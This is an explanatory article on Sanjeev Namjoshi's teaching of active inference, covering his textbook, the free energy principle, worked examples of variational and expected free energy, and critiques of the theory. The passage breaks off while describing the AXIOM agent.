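# Sanjeev Namjoshi's teaching on active inference

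## What Namjoshi teaches, where and why

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that grew out of computational neuroscience. It starts from the observation that an agent, whether an animal or a program, has no direct access to the state of the world. It must use its sensations to infer whatever it does not know, including what it should do next. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the theory from the early 2000s onward, along with the free energy principle, a more general claim about things that persist. Both have a reputation for being very hard to follow.

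Sanjeev Namjoshi is a machine learning engineer with a doctorate in neuroscience who teaches active inference to other engineers. Namjoshi teaches through group sessions at the Active Inference Institute (a community-run organization for education and research in the field), two podcast interviews, an open database of the literature, and a textbook that MIT Press published in March 2026. Namjoshi appears to have written no blog or essays on the subject. The book is therefore the carefully prepared account of the mathematics, while Namjoshi's views on wider questions, such as how far governments should regulate AI, come mostly from conversation and are stated less precisely.

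### Career and employers

Namjoshi started in molecular biology and spent three years of graduate school on yeast genetics before switching to neuroscience. Namjoshi's doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin covered bioinformatics, antidepressant development and the molecular basis of learning and memory, according to *KUNGFU.AI Welcomes Sanjeev Namjoshi*, an announcement by a company that later hired Namjoshi. In the first of two postdoctoral posts, at Wake Forest in North Carolina, Namjoshi worked on models of human behavior that used reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Namjoshi had therefore used reinforcement learning in a laboratory before comparing it with active inference, a rival method.

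Namjoshi changed direction in 2018, during that first post. While trying to write a grant application and beginning to want to leave academia, Namjoshi came across Friston's 2013 paper "Life as we know it". The paper opens with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's question of how physics and chemistry can account for what happens inside the boundary of a living organism. Friston's answer, roughly, is that anything that maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings will behave as if it were predicting those surroundings. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024), a long podcast interview, Namjoshi recalled being inspired by the paper and understanding none of it. Namjoshi then spent about three years exploring the subject, as each paper led to another unfamiliar field and it was never clear where to stop.

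Namjoshi's jobs also moved toward active inference. Namjoshi held data science posts at three companies and worked as a senior machine learning engineer at KUNGFU.AI. By early 2024 Namjoshi was working at VERSES, an AI company whose research laboratory publishes work on active inference, some of it with Friston. By 2026 Namjoshi had moved again. *Sanjeev Namjoshi Questions Notes*, an interviewer's list of questions about the finished textbook, introduces Namjoshi as a machine learning engineer at Noumenal Labs. Patrick Huembeli, a founding research engineer at Noumenal, says the work there combines probabilistic modelling, physics and AI to make robots that adapt to the real world.

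VERSES has an obvious interest in active inference catching on, and Noumenal works on closely related ideas. On a personal website that still lists VERSES as the employer, Namjoshi writes that active inference and the free energy principle "may be key to unlocking further progress toward artificial general intelligence", and lists robotics, logistics and autonomous vehicles as likely uses. These are an insider's hopes, so they warrant some skepticism. The explanations of the mathematics don't need the same caution, because a patient reader can check the derivations.

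### Sessions, interviews and a database

Namjoshi teaches active inference because the field had no good introduction for newcomers. Its papers often draw on neuroscience, physics, statistics, cognitive science and philosophy at once, and a newcomer who lacks one of these gets stuck. Namjoshi also thought the timing mattered, because active inference seemed to be about where deep learning had been in the 2000s, with many ideas but few people working on them. A clear resource could bring in students, roboticists and machine learning engineers who would never work through the neurobiology.

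In *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, an early 2024 episode of the podcast Hidden Layers, Namjoshi also says that the theory's breadth has been both its strength and its weakness. It attracts attention because it unifies so much, but each added field makes it harder to explain. This gave the theory a certain mystique and led to the belief that it is too difficult for ordinary engineers. Namjoshi considers both misconceptions. In his view, a machine learning engineer would recognize the mechanism without the biology.

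Namjoshi's teaching began with a textbook that Namjoshi was still writing. The Active Inference Institute's *January 2023 Newsletter* (2023) announced a new group, Fundamentals of Active Inference, that would work through it. Namjoshi led chapter presentations, reviews of the accompanying code and feedback sessions, so the participants were both students and test readers. The institute's *March 2023 Newsletter* (2023) called the group's progress impressive. This was a sensible way to write the book, because Namjoshi's complaint about the field is that outsiders cannot get in, though people who join an institute devoted to active inference are not quite the outsiders the book is for.

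By August 2023 Namjoshi's plans had grown to include Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix text with code a reader can run), simulations, video lectures and interactive software to go with the text. The project was then a single textbook on active inference, Bayesian mechanics and the free energy principle. By the Hidden Layers interview a few months later, it had become two volumes. A draft of the first volume was due that June, and publication was planned, "maybe optimistically", for early the following year, but it took about a year longer.

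Of the two interviews, the one on Hidden Layers is the better introduction. Its host, Ron Green, had read early chapters of Namjoshi's book, and the conversation goes step by step from Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea that perception is a kind of inference to the modern view that the brain predicts its own sensory input. Namjoshi's former employer, KUNGFU.AI, publishes the podcast, so the talk is friendly, and Green often asks for clarification but seldom for proof. Machine Learning Street Talk released its interview on 22 October 2024, shortly after Namjoshi had submitted the book to MIT Press. It runs for two hours and 45 minutes and covers a much wider range of topics, including culture, social media, regulation and what it would mean for a machine to choose its own goals.

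In April 2025 Namjoshi released aif-fep-db, an open-source repository for finding and sorting the literature on active inference and the free energy principle. The Active Inference Institute's *April 2025 Newsletter* (2025) invited readers to build on it. The database doesn't explain the subject, but it addresses a problem Namjoshi had in 2018, which was not knowing what to read next.

The book came out on 17 March 2026, and the Institute went back to teaching from it, now in its finished form. The Active Inference Institute's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) had announced a study group for April. The group first met on 21 April, according to the Institute's *April 2026 Newsletter* (2026), and by June it was meeting weekly and posting its recordings online.

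### The textbook and its readers

In *Fundamentals of Active Inference*, Namjoshi (2026) aims to teach engineers the whole subject from first principles. One bookseller lists the book at 644 pages and another at 576. Namjoshi described its three-part plan in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview.

The opening part of the book covers the background. It treats the modeller as an agent inside an environment that produces its observations, where its own actions change what it observes next, whereas a statistician ordinarily fits a model to data from a process they stand outside. It then introduces the tools the theory needs, including predictive coding (a scheme in which each layer of a network predicts the activity of the layer below and passes only the errors upward) and approximate methods of Bayesian inference. The middle part covers active inference itself, including the key papers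 and the state of the art. The book covers both versions of the theory, one for quantities that vary smoothly over time and one for a world divided into separate states and steps. The last part covers extensions, applications and a history of the fields that contributed to the theory.

The publisher describes the style of *Fundamentals of Active Inference* as conversational and "free of proofs, lemmas, and theorems". This suits engineers who want a working simulation, since they need to know what to compute and why but can usually do without a proof that the computation converges. However, some of the sharpest disputes about the free energy principle concern whether its general mathematical claims hold and under which assumptions, and readers who want to judge those disputes will need to find the proofs elsewhere.

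The claim that there was no way into the field before is too strong, because Parr, Pezzulo and Friston's *Active Inference* (2022), also from MIT Press, had already given it a textbook. In early 2023 the Institute was running two reading groups on that book alongside the one on Namjoshi's draft. But *Active Inference* did not focus on engineers. Its publisher says that it emphasizes what the free energy principle implies about how the brain works, and its examples are models of perception, attention, memory and planning. One chapter is about neurobiology. The two books still overlap, because another chapter offers a recipe for designing models, which is what an engineer would look for.

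The gap that Namjoshi fills is real but narrower than "no entry point" suggests. A library summary says that *Fundamentals of active inference* is for engineers "interested in implementing these models in simulations", which is not quite how a neuroscientist would state the purpose of a textbook. Friston, whose own book competes with Namjoshi's, calls it "an encyclopedic resource" in his endorsement. Because Friston founded the theory, his endorsement is good evidence that the book presents active inference as its originators understand it, but not that the theory is right.

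The price of Namjoshi's book works against the aim of a wider readership. One Australian bookshop sells the hardback for 399.99 Australian dollars. The 2022 textbook costs 42 US dollars in hardback and is in the Directory of Open Access Books, so anyone can read it for free. Many newcomers may start with the study group's free recordings.

### The free energy principle, active inference and Bayesian mechanics

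People in the field often use these three names loosely, and Namjoshi spends some effort on pulling them apart.

The free energy principle is the most general. It says that systems which persist can be described as minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. This quantity is related to surprise, which here means how improbable an observation is under the agent's own model of the world. A fish on a riverbank, for example, is getting very surprising observations, and it will die if they continue. An agent usually cannot calculate surprise directly, but it can calculate variational free energy, which is never smaller than surprise. Reducing free energy therefore lowers the upper limit on the agent's surprise.

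Namjoshi argues in the Hidden Layers interview that anything alive must be minimizing variational free energy, because otherwise it would be dead. Namjoshi offers this only as a heuristic. No observation could contradict the argument as stated, because it treats every living thing as a minimizer. According to the *Questions Notes*, the textbook calls the free energy principle a priori, meaning that it does not rest on experiment. Any support from evidence therefore has to come through the particular models people build with it.

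Many of those models come from active inference, which applies the principle to agents that perceive and act, especially creatures with brains. Namjoshi uses hunger as an example. The brain expects blood glucose to stay within a certain range, and when the level falls too low, the body's signals no longer match that expectation. The brain can remove the mismatch by revising its expectation, which is perception and learning, or by getting the body to eat, which makes the expectation come true. Both minimize variational free energy, perception by fitting the model to the world and action by changing the world to fit the model. Namjoshi stresses that the theory does not treat perception and action as separate modules. Namjoshi presents active inference as one view among many in neuroscience, with a growing following, rather than as settled science. An engineer can set the biological question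 aside and ask only whether the method works.

Bayesian mechanics moves the principle from brains toward physics. It is the study of how dynamical systems, meaning any collections of variables that interact and change over time, stay distinct from their surroundings. A living body, for example, is an arrangement of particles that has so far avoided thermal equilibrium, the condition in which nothing would distinguish it from its environment. Bayesian mechanics is an attempt to describe this avoidance as a kind of inference. Namjoshi calls the field very theoretical and still under development.

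Much of the confusion comes from the field's history, because papers from different years use the same words with different meanings. According to Namjoshi, Friston's early work described the cortex using ideas about unsupervised learning developed in the 1990s by Geoffrey Hinton, Zoubin Ghahramani, David MacKay and others. Around 2006 the work expanded to include action, and papers presented active inference and the free energy principle more or less as one thing. The two began to separate around 2010. The discrete-state version of active inference followed in about 2015, and the free energy principle grew into Bayesian mechanics from about 2018.

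Namjoshi's own account of Bayesian mechanics also changed slightly. In early 2024 Namjoshi described it as the attempt to formalize the free energy principle itself in statistical physics, and by October as one of two applications of the principle, alongside active inference. Namjoshi concedes that the lines can blur. The later version is easier to teach from and matches the division of the books. The second volume is devoted to Bayesian mechanics. Namjoshi expected in October 2024 to submit it the following year but was still writing it in 2026. There was no need to hold back the first volume until then, because readers can build an agent with active inference alone.

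## The mathematics as ordinary machine learning

Namjoshi says in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* that active inference, without the biology, is a "quite simple and elegant" piece of machine learning. Engineers already use most of its parts if they work with time series or with partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard model of a decision-maker that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. One way to check this is to build up the mechanism in the order Namjoshi teaches it and see which parts are unfamiliar.

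### The agent, its environment and Bayes' theorem

Namjoshi starts with a loop between an agent and its environment. The environment is in some state and produces an observation. The agent uses the observation to work out which state the environment is probably in, then acts. The action changes the environment, which produces the next observation. In a simulation, the programmer writes both the agent and the environment. With a robot, the programmer writes only the agent, which sensors and motors connect to the real world.

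The generative process and the generative model are easy to confuse. The generative process is the environment, which produces the agent's observations. The generative model is the agent's joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations, written p(o,s), and it may be quite wrong about the environment. Teaching examples tend to hide this difference, and so make the agent's job look easier than it would be in practice. In *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time*, van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2025) work through a standard example in which an agent looks for a reward in a T-shaped maze. They give the agent's model exactly the states that the maze has, and note that a realistic environment would be much more complex than the model.

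In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Namjoshi's example is an agent that senses whether it is wet and must infer whether it is raining. Its model has two ingredients. The prior gives the probability of rain before the agent senses anything. The likelihood gives the probability of a wet reading if it is raining, and if it is not. Namjoshi gives no figures, so these are purely illustrative:

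- p(rain) = 0.7
- p(wet | rain) = 0.9
- p(wet | no rain) = 0.2

Now the agent gets a wet reading. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for "rain and wet" and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for "no rain and wet". These add up to p(wet) = 0.69. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of rain is 0.63/0.69, or 0.913. The agent's belief in rain, which is only a number stored in the program, has gone up from 0.7 to 0.913, and in this framework that update is perception. Namjoshi says that an agent this simple takes about ten lines of code.

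The same total gives the surprise of the observation, −ln 0.69 = 0.371 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A dry reading has a probability of 0.31, so its surprise would be 1.171 nats.

### Variational free energy as a loss function

Adding up the total was easy because there were only two states. Thirty yes-or-no variables would have more than a billion combinations, and the agent might have to go through them all again at every time step. This is why people call the exact posterior intractable.

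Machine learning's usual way out is to turn the calculation into an optimization. The agent picks a manageable distribution q(s) as its guess at the posterior, then adjusts it until some loss function is as low as possible. Here the loss function is variational free energy:

F[q] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(o,s) )

The agent has everything it needs to calculate this, because it chose q itself and p(o,s) is just the prior times the likelihood. It never needs the troublesome total p(o). To see why a low F means a good guess, replace p(o,s) with the equivalent p(s|o) p(o):

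F[q] = Σ q(s) ln( q(s) / p(s|o) ) − ln p(o)

The sum is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the true posterior, which measures how far apart the two are. It is never negative and is zero only when they match. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is surprise. So F equals surprise plus the error in the guess.

Suppose the agent ignores the wet reading and keeps q at its prior. Then F = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.63) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.06) = 0.557. That is 0.186 more than the surprise, and 0.186 is exactly the divergence from the true posterior. Other guesses give other values:

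| Guess q(rain) | F | Excess over surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the prior) | 0.557 | 0.186 |
| 0.8 | 0.432 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 0.372 | 0.001 |
| 0.913 (the posterior) | 0.371 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.462 | 0.091 |

An agent that minimizes F by gradient descent reaches 0.913 without using Bayes' theorem directly. Overconfidence also raises F, as the last row shows.

In chapter 4 of the book, Namjoshi uses Jensen's inequality to prove that F can never fall below surprise. For a function that curves upward, such as −ln, the function of an average is never greater than the average of the function. Surprise is −ln of the average of p(o,s)/q(s), weighted by q. F is the average of −ln of the same ratio, with the same weights, so it is at least as large as surprise. The publisher advertises the book as free of proofs, so this seems to be an exception.

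The mathematics so far is not new to engineers. F is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which engineers maximize when they train variational autoencoders. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, expects anyone with a background in machine learning or Bayesian statistics to know it already. Andrews traces the technique's use in machine learning to work by Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp in 1993.

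Real agents rarely close the gap completely, because they can only search among fairly simple guesses. Namjoshi's agents use Gaussian distributions for continuous quantities and categorical distributions (lists of probabilities) for discrete states. Another common simplification is to treat the unknowns as independent. If either rain or a sprinkler could have made the ground wet, evidence for the sprinkler should lower the agent's belief in rain. A guess that treats the two as independent cannot represent this connection, so some of the gap remains however long the agent optimizes.

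### Lowering surprise by acting

When q reaches 0.913, F has fallen to 0.371. Perception cannot lower it further while the reading stays wet, because changing a belief does not change how improbable the observation was. But the agent can act to get a different observation.

To put illustrative numbers on Namjoshi's hunger example, suppose the brain's model gives a healthy blood sugar reading a probability of 0.95 and a low one 0.05. A low reading then has a surprise of 3.0 nats, and correctly inferring that the body is short of sugar doesn't reduce it. Eating lowers the surprise to 0.05 nats by restoring the healthy reading the model predicted, which is why Namjoshi calls action a kind of prediction. Namjoshi compares the simplest version of this to a thermostat, which corrects any departure from its set point.

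Using a probability as a set point is odd, though, because the 0.95 has to serve as both a forecast and a goal. An animal in a famine that learned to forecast accurately would come to expect low glucose, and so have less reason to look for food. Namjoshi makes a related point with an agent whose model makes being away from a fire surprising. The agent would walk into the fire to reduce its surprise, and be destroyed. Low surprise therefore keeps an agent alive only if its model already expects the right things. Namjoshi credits evolution and learning with giving animals such models. Someone has to build the right expectations into an artificial agent, or arrange for it to learn them.

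### States, parameters and actions as unknowns

Namjoshi calls variational free energy a sort of universal loss function. The agent can estimate anything it does not know by minimizing F with respect to that unknown. So far the unknown has been a state, whether it is raining. It could also be a model parameter, such as how often it rains, and estimating that is learning.

The learning rule that van Oostrum and colleagues set out for discrete models is close to counting. Suppose the agent's 0.7 probability of rain came from seven rainy days and three dry ones. After the wet reading the agent is only 91.3% sure that it rained, so it adds 0.913 to the rainy count and 0.087 to the dry count. Its new probability of rain is 7.913/11, or 0.719.

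States and parameters depend on each other, so it is unclear which to estimate first. Namjoshi describes two solutions for continuous models. Dynamic expectation maximization assumes that parameters change slowly, holds them fixed while it estimates the states, and then updates the parameters. Generalized filtering updates both together. Its early estimates of the states are poor, but they improve as the parameters do. Alternating between unknowns is also standard in machine learning outside active inference. Van Oostrum and colleagues point out that the usual learning rule for discrete models is only the first round of a well-known alternating algorithm. This rule does not, in general, reach the minimum of the full free energy, F, so the claim that everything minimizes F is slightly idealized.

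Actions are the last unknown, and here the match with ordinary inference is weakest. The agent infers what it will do, just as it infers whether it is raining. Van Oostrum and colleagues write down a single F that covers states, parameters and plans, but they need two additions to make the agent choose useful plans. The first is a distribution of preferred observations, which they keep separate from the generative model. This avoids the famine problem but adds something that is not a belief about the world. The second is a prior over plans based on expected free energy, the score that active inference uses to compare possible futures. This prior depends on what the agent has already observed, and they concede that one could object to calling it a prior.

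Namjoshi's claim therefore holds up very well for perception and learning. For planning, an engineer would still recognize the components, but combining them this way is a design choice that Bayes' theorem alone does not require.

### What Namjoshi leaves out

The presentation is simple partly because Namjoshi leaves the discussion of Markov blankets for the second book. These are the sensory and active states that statistically separate an agent's internal states from its environment. Namjoshi says they are already implicit in the loop, since the agent's observations and actions are the blanket. That is enough for an engineer, who decides where the program stops and the environment begins, but a reader who wants to know whether a cell, a storm or a city counts as an agent needs more. The answer depends on how sharply a system must be separated from its surroundings for the free energy principle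 to apply, which researchers in Bayesian mechanics are still working out.

Namjoshi also tells readers of the first book to forget the free energy they may have met in physics, because variational free energy is a statistical quantity and Helmholtz free energy is a physical one. Andrews agrees and explains how the name passed from physics to statistics. The physicist Richard Feynman used a variational method to approximate the free energy of real physical systems. Machine learning researchers later borrowed the method for statistics and kept the name, although their version no longer measured anything physical. Leaving out the physics spares beginners a lot of confusion, but they have to take the analogy with physics on trust until the second volume, and the free energy principle's grander claims depend on that analogy.

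Finally, Namjoshi separates surprise in the technical sense from the feeling. In the rain example, a wet reading had a surprise of 0.371 nats even though it was the more likely of the two readings and would startle nobody. People also seek out the feeling, in jokes and magic tricks. Namjoshi does not always keep the two senses apart in conversation, and in the Hidden Layers interview explains minimizing surprise in the psychological sense first. This is a helpful introduction, but it invites the objection that people like surprises. Namjoshi can then answer only with admitted speculation about curiosity and safe ways to explore.

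### Whether the free energy principle can be tested

The loss function does not depend on the free energy principle being true. Namjoshi argues that living things must minimize free energy or they would be dead, but this argument is much weaker than the derivation above. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, Namjoshi admits that it is a bit of a tautology and says this is because the principle is a description.

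Namjoshi illustrates this with an example from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Four chemicals turn into one another in a cycle, from A to B to C to D and back to A. The cycle also helps to make a wall that keeps the chemicals close together. If the wall starts to break down, raw materials come in from outside and the cycle repairs it. This chemistry explains why the wall lasts. The system can also be described as minimizing free energy to preserve its boundary, but that description adds no further cause.

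Critics think this is a serious weakness. In *The myth of the Bayesian brain* (2025), an imagined critic complains that if everything is doing Bayesian inference, the idea "loses empirical bite". Proponents accept part of this criticism. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a review by Friston and colleagues, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and says it is not a falsifiable theory of how things behave. It compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, which you can use to simulate the path of a particular throw of a ball, but not to learn how to throw one.

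*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) accepts that the free energy principle can't be falsified but doubts the comparison with the principle of least action, which could in theory be false. It suggests Noether's theorem, which links symmetries to conservation laws, as a closer match, because the theorem only states a correspondence between mathematical objects. Being a tautology in this sense is not a flaw, since every proved theorem is one too, as the otherwise hostile essay *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* notes.

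Andrews goes furthest, arguing that it is a category mistake to ask whether the principle is true. The argument separates a model's structure, which is its bare mathematics, from its construal, which is what the mathematics is taken to represent. In 1910 Alfred Lotka published a set of equations about chemical reactions. In 1926 Vito Volterra used equivalent equations to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had flourished when the First World War stopped most fishing. It makes no sense to ask whether the equations are true until someone specifies whether they are about chemicals or fish. Andrews regards the free energy principle as a similarly empty formalism, which would explain how researchers have used it to support both materialist and dualist views of the mind. On this account, each model built with the principle has to be judged on its own merits.

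This is a good answer to the charge that the principle is unfalsifiable, but it also means that no evidence can support the principle. Andrews says the principle has no empirical support because it is not the kind of thing that could have any. Once a scientist chooses to model an organism this way, it follows mathematically that the organism in the model will minimize free energy. Namjoshi's argument from survival is then about a choice of description, and adds nothing to what we already knew about living things.

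It was reasonable for critics to ask for testable predictions. *On Bayesian mechanics* acknowledges that proponents first presented the principle as a theory, including a "unified brain theory", and only later came to discuss it more as a modelling framework.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (Gershman, 2019) had already described a difficulty with judging models one at a time. Applications differ in their generative models, their approximations and their accounts of what neurons do, so when one fails, its author can change any of these and keep the principle. A success may also be due to an assumption that rival theories share, such as the idea that the brain does some kind of Bayesian inference. A successful model is therefore evidence for active inference only if a rival model without the distinctive parts of active inference does worse.

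Some of what Namjoshi teaches is specific enough to test in this way. In the Hidden Layers interview, Namjoshi says that, according to the theory, the brain literally calculates variational free energy, and some neurons carry predictions while others carry the errors. Recordings from the cortex could count against that. An engineer's agent is even easier to judge, because its generative model is in the code and it has a task. If it does worse than a standard method on the same task, the derivation of F doesn't make up for that.

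## Planning, curiosity and the case against rival methods

The hungry agent in the last section eats when its blood sugar drops, but it never shops in the morning so it will have food at night. Namjoshi says active inference models had this limitation for about their first ten years. They were continuous models, built on the version of the theory for smoothly varying quantities. In these models, differential equations describe how the agent's estimates change from moment to moment, and action works like a reflex, correcting whatever mismatch the agent senses now.

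Between about 2013 and 2015, Friston and others who wanted to model planning moved from continuous to discrete models. With separate states and time steps, an agent can list possible sequences of actions and compare them. Active inference researchers call such a sequence a policy, but Namjoshi suggests "plan" because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Discrete models are also easier to compute with, since averaging over possible futures takes sums and matrix multiplication instead of integrals.

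Namjoshi thinks this was mostly for convenience, and expects that active inference will eventually have to plan in continuous worlds too. That work is still at an early stage. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) built a game like Pong in which the agent slides a bat under a falling ball. The agent tracks 15 continuous quantities, simulates a few hundred random plans at each step and carries out the first action of the best one. Earlier active inference agents had played such games on grids as small as five squares by six.

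### Expected free energy

To compare plans, an agent needs a score for observations it has not made yet. Variational free energy does not provide one, because calculating it takes an actual observation. Discrete models use expected free energy instead, which van Oostrum and colleagues write in this form:

G(plan) = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

The first part, epistemic value, measures how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change after it receives the observations. The second part is the average log probability of those observations under the agent's prior preferences. A lower G means a better plan.

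Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an agent can stay put or look outside to see whether it is raining. The agent would find out for certain by looking, but it prefers to stay warm, so looking lowers its log preference by 0.3 nats. Staying put gives it no information and scores zero.

- If the agent's belief in rain is 50%, the answer is worth ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Looking scores −0.693 + 0.3 = −0.393, so it is the better plan.
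- If the belief is 95%, the answer is worth only 0.199 nats. Looking scores +0.101, so the agent should stay put.

The two plans are equally good when the agent is about 91% sure of rain. The agent in the last section was 91.3% sure after its wet reading, so it would stay where it was, but only by a small margin.

In active inference, the same equation that makes an agent pursue its goals also makes it explore while it is uncertain and stop when it knows enough. Namjoshi thinks this feature is what separates active inference from reinforcement learning, and he links it to survival. An animal that will be hungry tomorrow benefits from finding out today where the food is, even if it has to tolerate some uncertainty on the way.

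But an agent can also have good reason to look outside without any curiosity term. Suppose it is about to go out, a wrong decision about the umbrella loses it 1 unit of reward, and looking loses it 0.3. If it gives rain a 50% chance, deciding without looking loses 0.5 on average, so the agent looks. If it gives rain a 95% chance, it loses only 0.05 on average, so it doesn't look. This is the classical value of information, which depends entirely on the decisions the information improves. To calculate it, the agent must work out in advance what it would do after every possible observation, which quickly becomes unmanageable. Epistemic value is a substitute that takes less computation but is cruder, since the agent in the first example would give up reward to learn the weather even if it never went out.

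### Where the curiosity term comes from

Researchers in reinforcement learning often add a bonus for exploring. Namjoshi claims that active inference doesn't need to add anything, because curiosity emerges from expected free energy. That still leaves the question of where expected free energy itself comes from.

The usual argument is that agents minimize free energy, so an agent that plans must expect to choose plans that keep future free energy low. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) derived the free energy of a future observation by making the formula for variational free energy depend on a plan and averaging it over the observations the agent expects. The result keeps the main properties of the original, including that it is never smaller than the (expected) surprise, but it does not favor exploration. It equals expected free energy plus expected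 information gain, which cancels the curiosity term in expected free energy. In the rain example, looking would score −0.393 + 0.693 = 0.3, against zero for staying put. The score would be 0.3 whatever the agent believed about the rain, so the agent would never look.

Recovering expected free energy requires subtracting the information gain, so Millidge and colleagues conclude that the curiosity term is there "by construction". They object to the derivation, not to the use of the term, and even propose another objective that includes it, based on the difference between the future an agent predicts and the future it wants. It seems right to measure Namjoshi's claim against their objection, because a term added by hand is no less ad hoc than a bonus.

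de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, offer a way to reconnect the two quantities. They add preferences to the generative model, along with three "epistemic priors". One favors plans that keep many future states open, another favors states with predictable observations, and the third favors observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. They then prove that minimizing ordinary variational free energy on this enlarged model means minimizing the average expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. An engineer could therefore use one objective for perception and planning, which is a real gain in simplicity.

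Curiosity still isn't a consequence of free energy minimization alone, because de Vries and colleagues chose the priors that produce it. These priors are also unusual because they contain the agent's current guess, q, and so change during the calculation, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. In *From pixels to planning* (2024), Friston and colleagues similarly describe planning as the result of placing priors over paths. A modeller can choose to do that, but the free energy principle doesn't require it.

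Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested the idea in a later, reviewed version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. In a T-shaped maze, the reward is in one of two arms, and a cue elsewhere shows which. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 runs. Two versions without them never visited the cue and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs, no better than guessing. The priors clearly work, but neither of these versions could anticipate how the cue would improve its later choice, unlike the agent with the umbrella. The test therefore doesn't show that planning for reward alone must fail.

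In a second maze, moves did not always have the intended effect. The standard method, which scores fixed plans by expected free energy, succeeded in 61% of runs, against 100% for the new method. A fixed plan cannot include "read the cue, then go where it points", so the standard agent undervalued the cue and often skipped it. The new agent chose an action for each state it might reach, which is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense. Namjoshi presents choosing between whole plans as a way active inference differs from reinforcement learning, but in this maze it put the standard agent at a disadvantage.

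### Temperature and tuning

Many reinforcement learning agents explore by choosing partly at random, and a temperature parameter controls how random they are. Namjoshi says that active inference agents do not need ad hoc parameters of this kind. In the standard discrete models, though, the agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to exp(−γG). The number γ, called precision, is the inverse of a temperature. Van Oostrum and colleagues effectively set γ to 1 by leaving it out, as does Heins in *Tutorial 1*, a guide to the active inference software pymdp.

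The choice matters a great deal in the rain example:

| Belief in rain | G of looking | Chance of looking at precision 1 | Chance of looking at precision 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.393 | 0.60 | 0.998 |
| 95% | +0.101 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Both columns use the same equation for G. At precision 1, the agent looks about half the time, whether or not looking is worthwhile, but at precision 16 it usually looks when that is worthwhile and usually doesn't otherwise.

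An engineer can avoid the parameter by always taking the best plan, as Kaul and colleagues do. But they multiply the preference term by 5, a number they set by hand, and when an agent weighs preferences against information, any such factor affects the balance. The sizes of the preferences affect it too. If the penalty for looking were 0.7 nats instead of 0.3, the agent would never look, because the answer to a yes-or-no question provides at most 0.693 nats of information.

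Namjoshi's claim holds up only in that epistemic value, unlike random choice, directs exploration toward things the agent doesn't know. That is a good reason to use epistemic value, but directed exploration isn't exclusive to active inference, since Millidge and colleagues point out that researchers have regularly proposed information gain as a bonus in reinforcement learning.

### Causes, data and computing power

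In *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, Namjoshi makes the bolder claim that active inference will turn out far more efficient than deep learning. Namjoshi argues that deep neural networks are usually discriminative, meaning they learn to map an input to a label. A generative model represents the process that produces the data, including what causes what. People know that a thrown ball will come down without solving equations of motion. An agent that knows causes could take similar shortcuts, so it should need less data and therefore less computing power.

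Namjoshi cautions that the explanation is partly speculation, that active inference is a long-term bet and "not there yet", and that its supporters still have to prove that it is better.

The weakest step in the argument is from calling a model "generative" to calling it "causal". A model of rain and wet sensor readings can combine the probability of rain with how often rain produces a wet reading, or the probability of a wet reading with how often rain accompanies one. Both can describe the same joint distribution, p(o,s), but only the first has the causal direction right. An agent can find this out by acting, for instance by wetting the sensor and seeing that no rain follows. Otherwise the engineer has to supply the causal structure.

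Namjoshi's contrast with deep learning was also out of date when he drew it. The host, Ron Green, immediately brought up Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which had learned to produce plausible reflections and moving liquid without anyone programming them in. Sora is both a deep neural network and a generative model. So are the language models behind the strongest general-purpose agents of late 2026. These models learn a probability distribution over text by predicting what comes next.

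Deep learning also does not always need enormous amounts of data. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes neural networks that learn a model of an Atari game and train an agent inside it. Models of this kind have achieved some of the best results on Atari 100k, a benchmark that limits practice to 100,000 steps per game.

Namjoshi also says that backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is a special case of predictive coding. Predictive coding can reproduce backpropagation, but in general it gives different updates, and being more general doesn't make it learn faster. In a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, where the weight from the hidden unit to the output is 1, predictive coding shifts the hidden unit's value until the errors on either side of it are equal. Both errors are then half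 the size that backpropagation would use. The two methods agree if the prediction of the output stays fixed while the errors settle.

### AXIOM

The most direct test of the efficiency claim comes from VERSES, where Namjoshi was working at the time of both interviews. In *AXIOM* (2025), Conor Heins and colleagues describe an active inference agent that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen. It has no neural network. Four connected models do the work:

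- The first groups pixels into objects, each with a position, color and shape.
- The second sorts the objects into types, so that what the agent learns about one ball applies to the next.
- The third keeps a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding or bouncing.
- The fourth predicts which motion comes next, and whether a reward follows, from the object's situation, its nearest neighbor and the agent's action.

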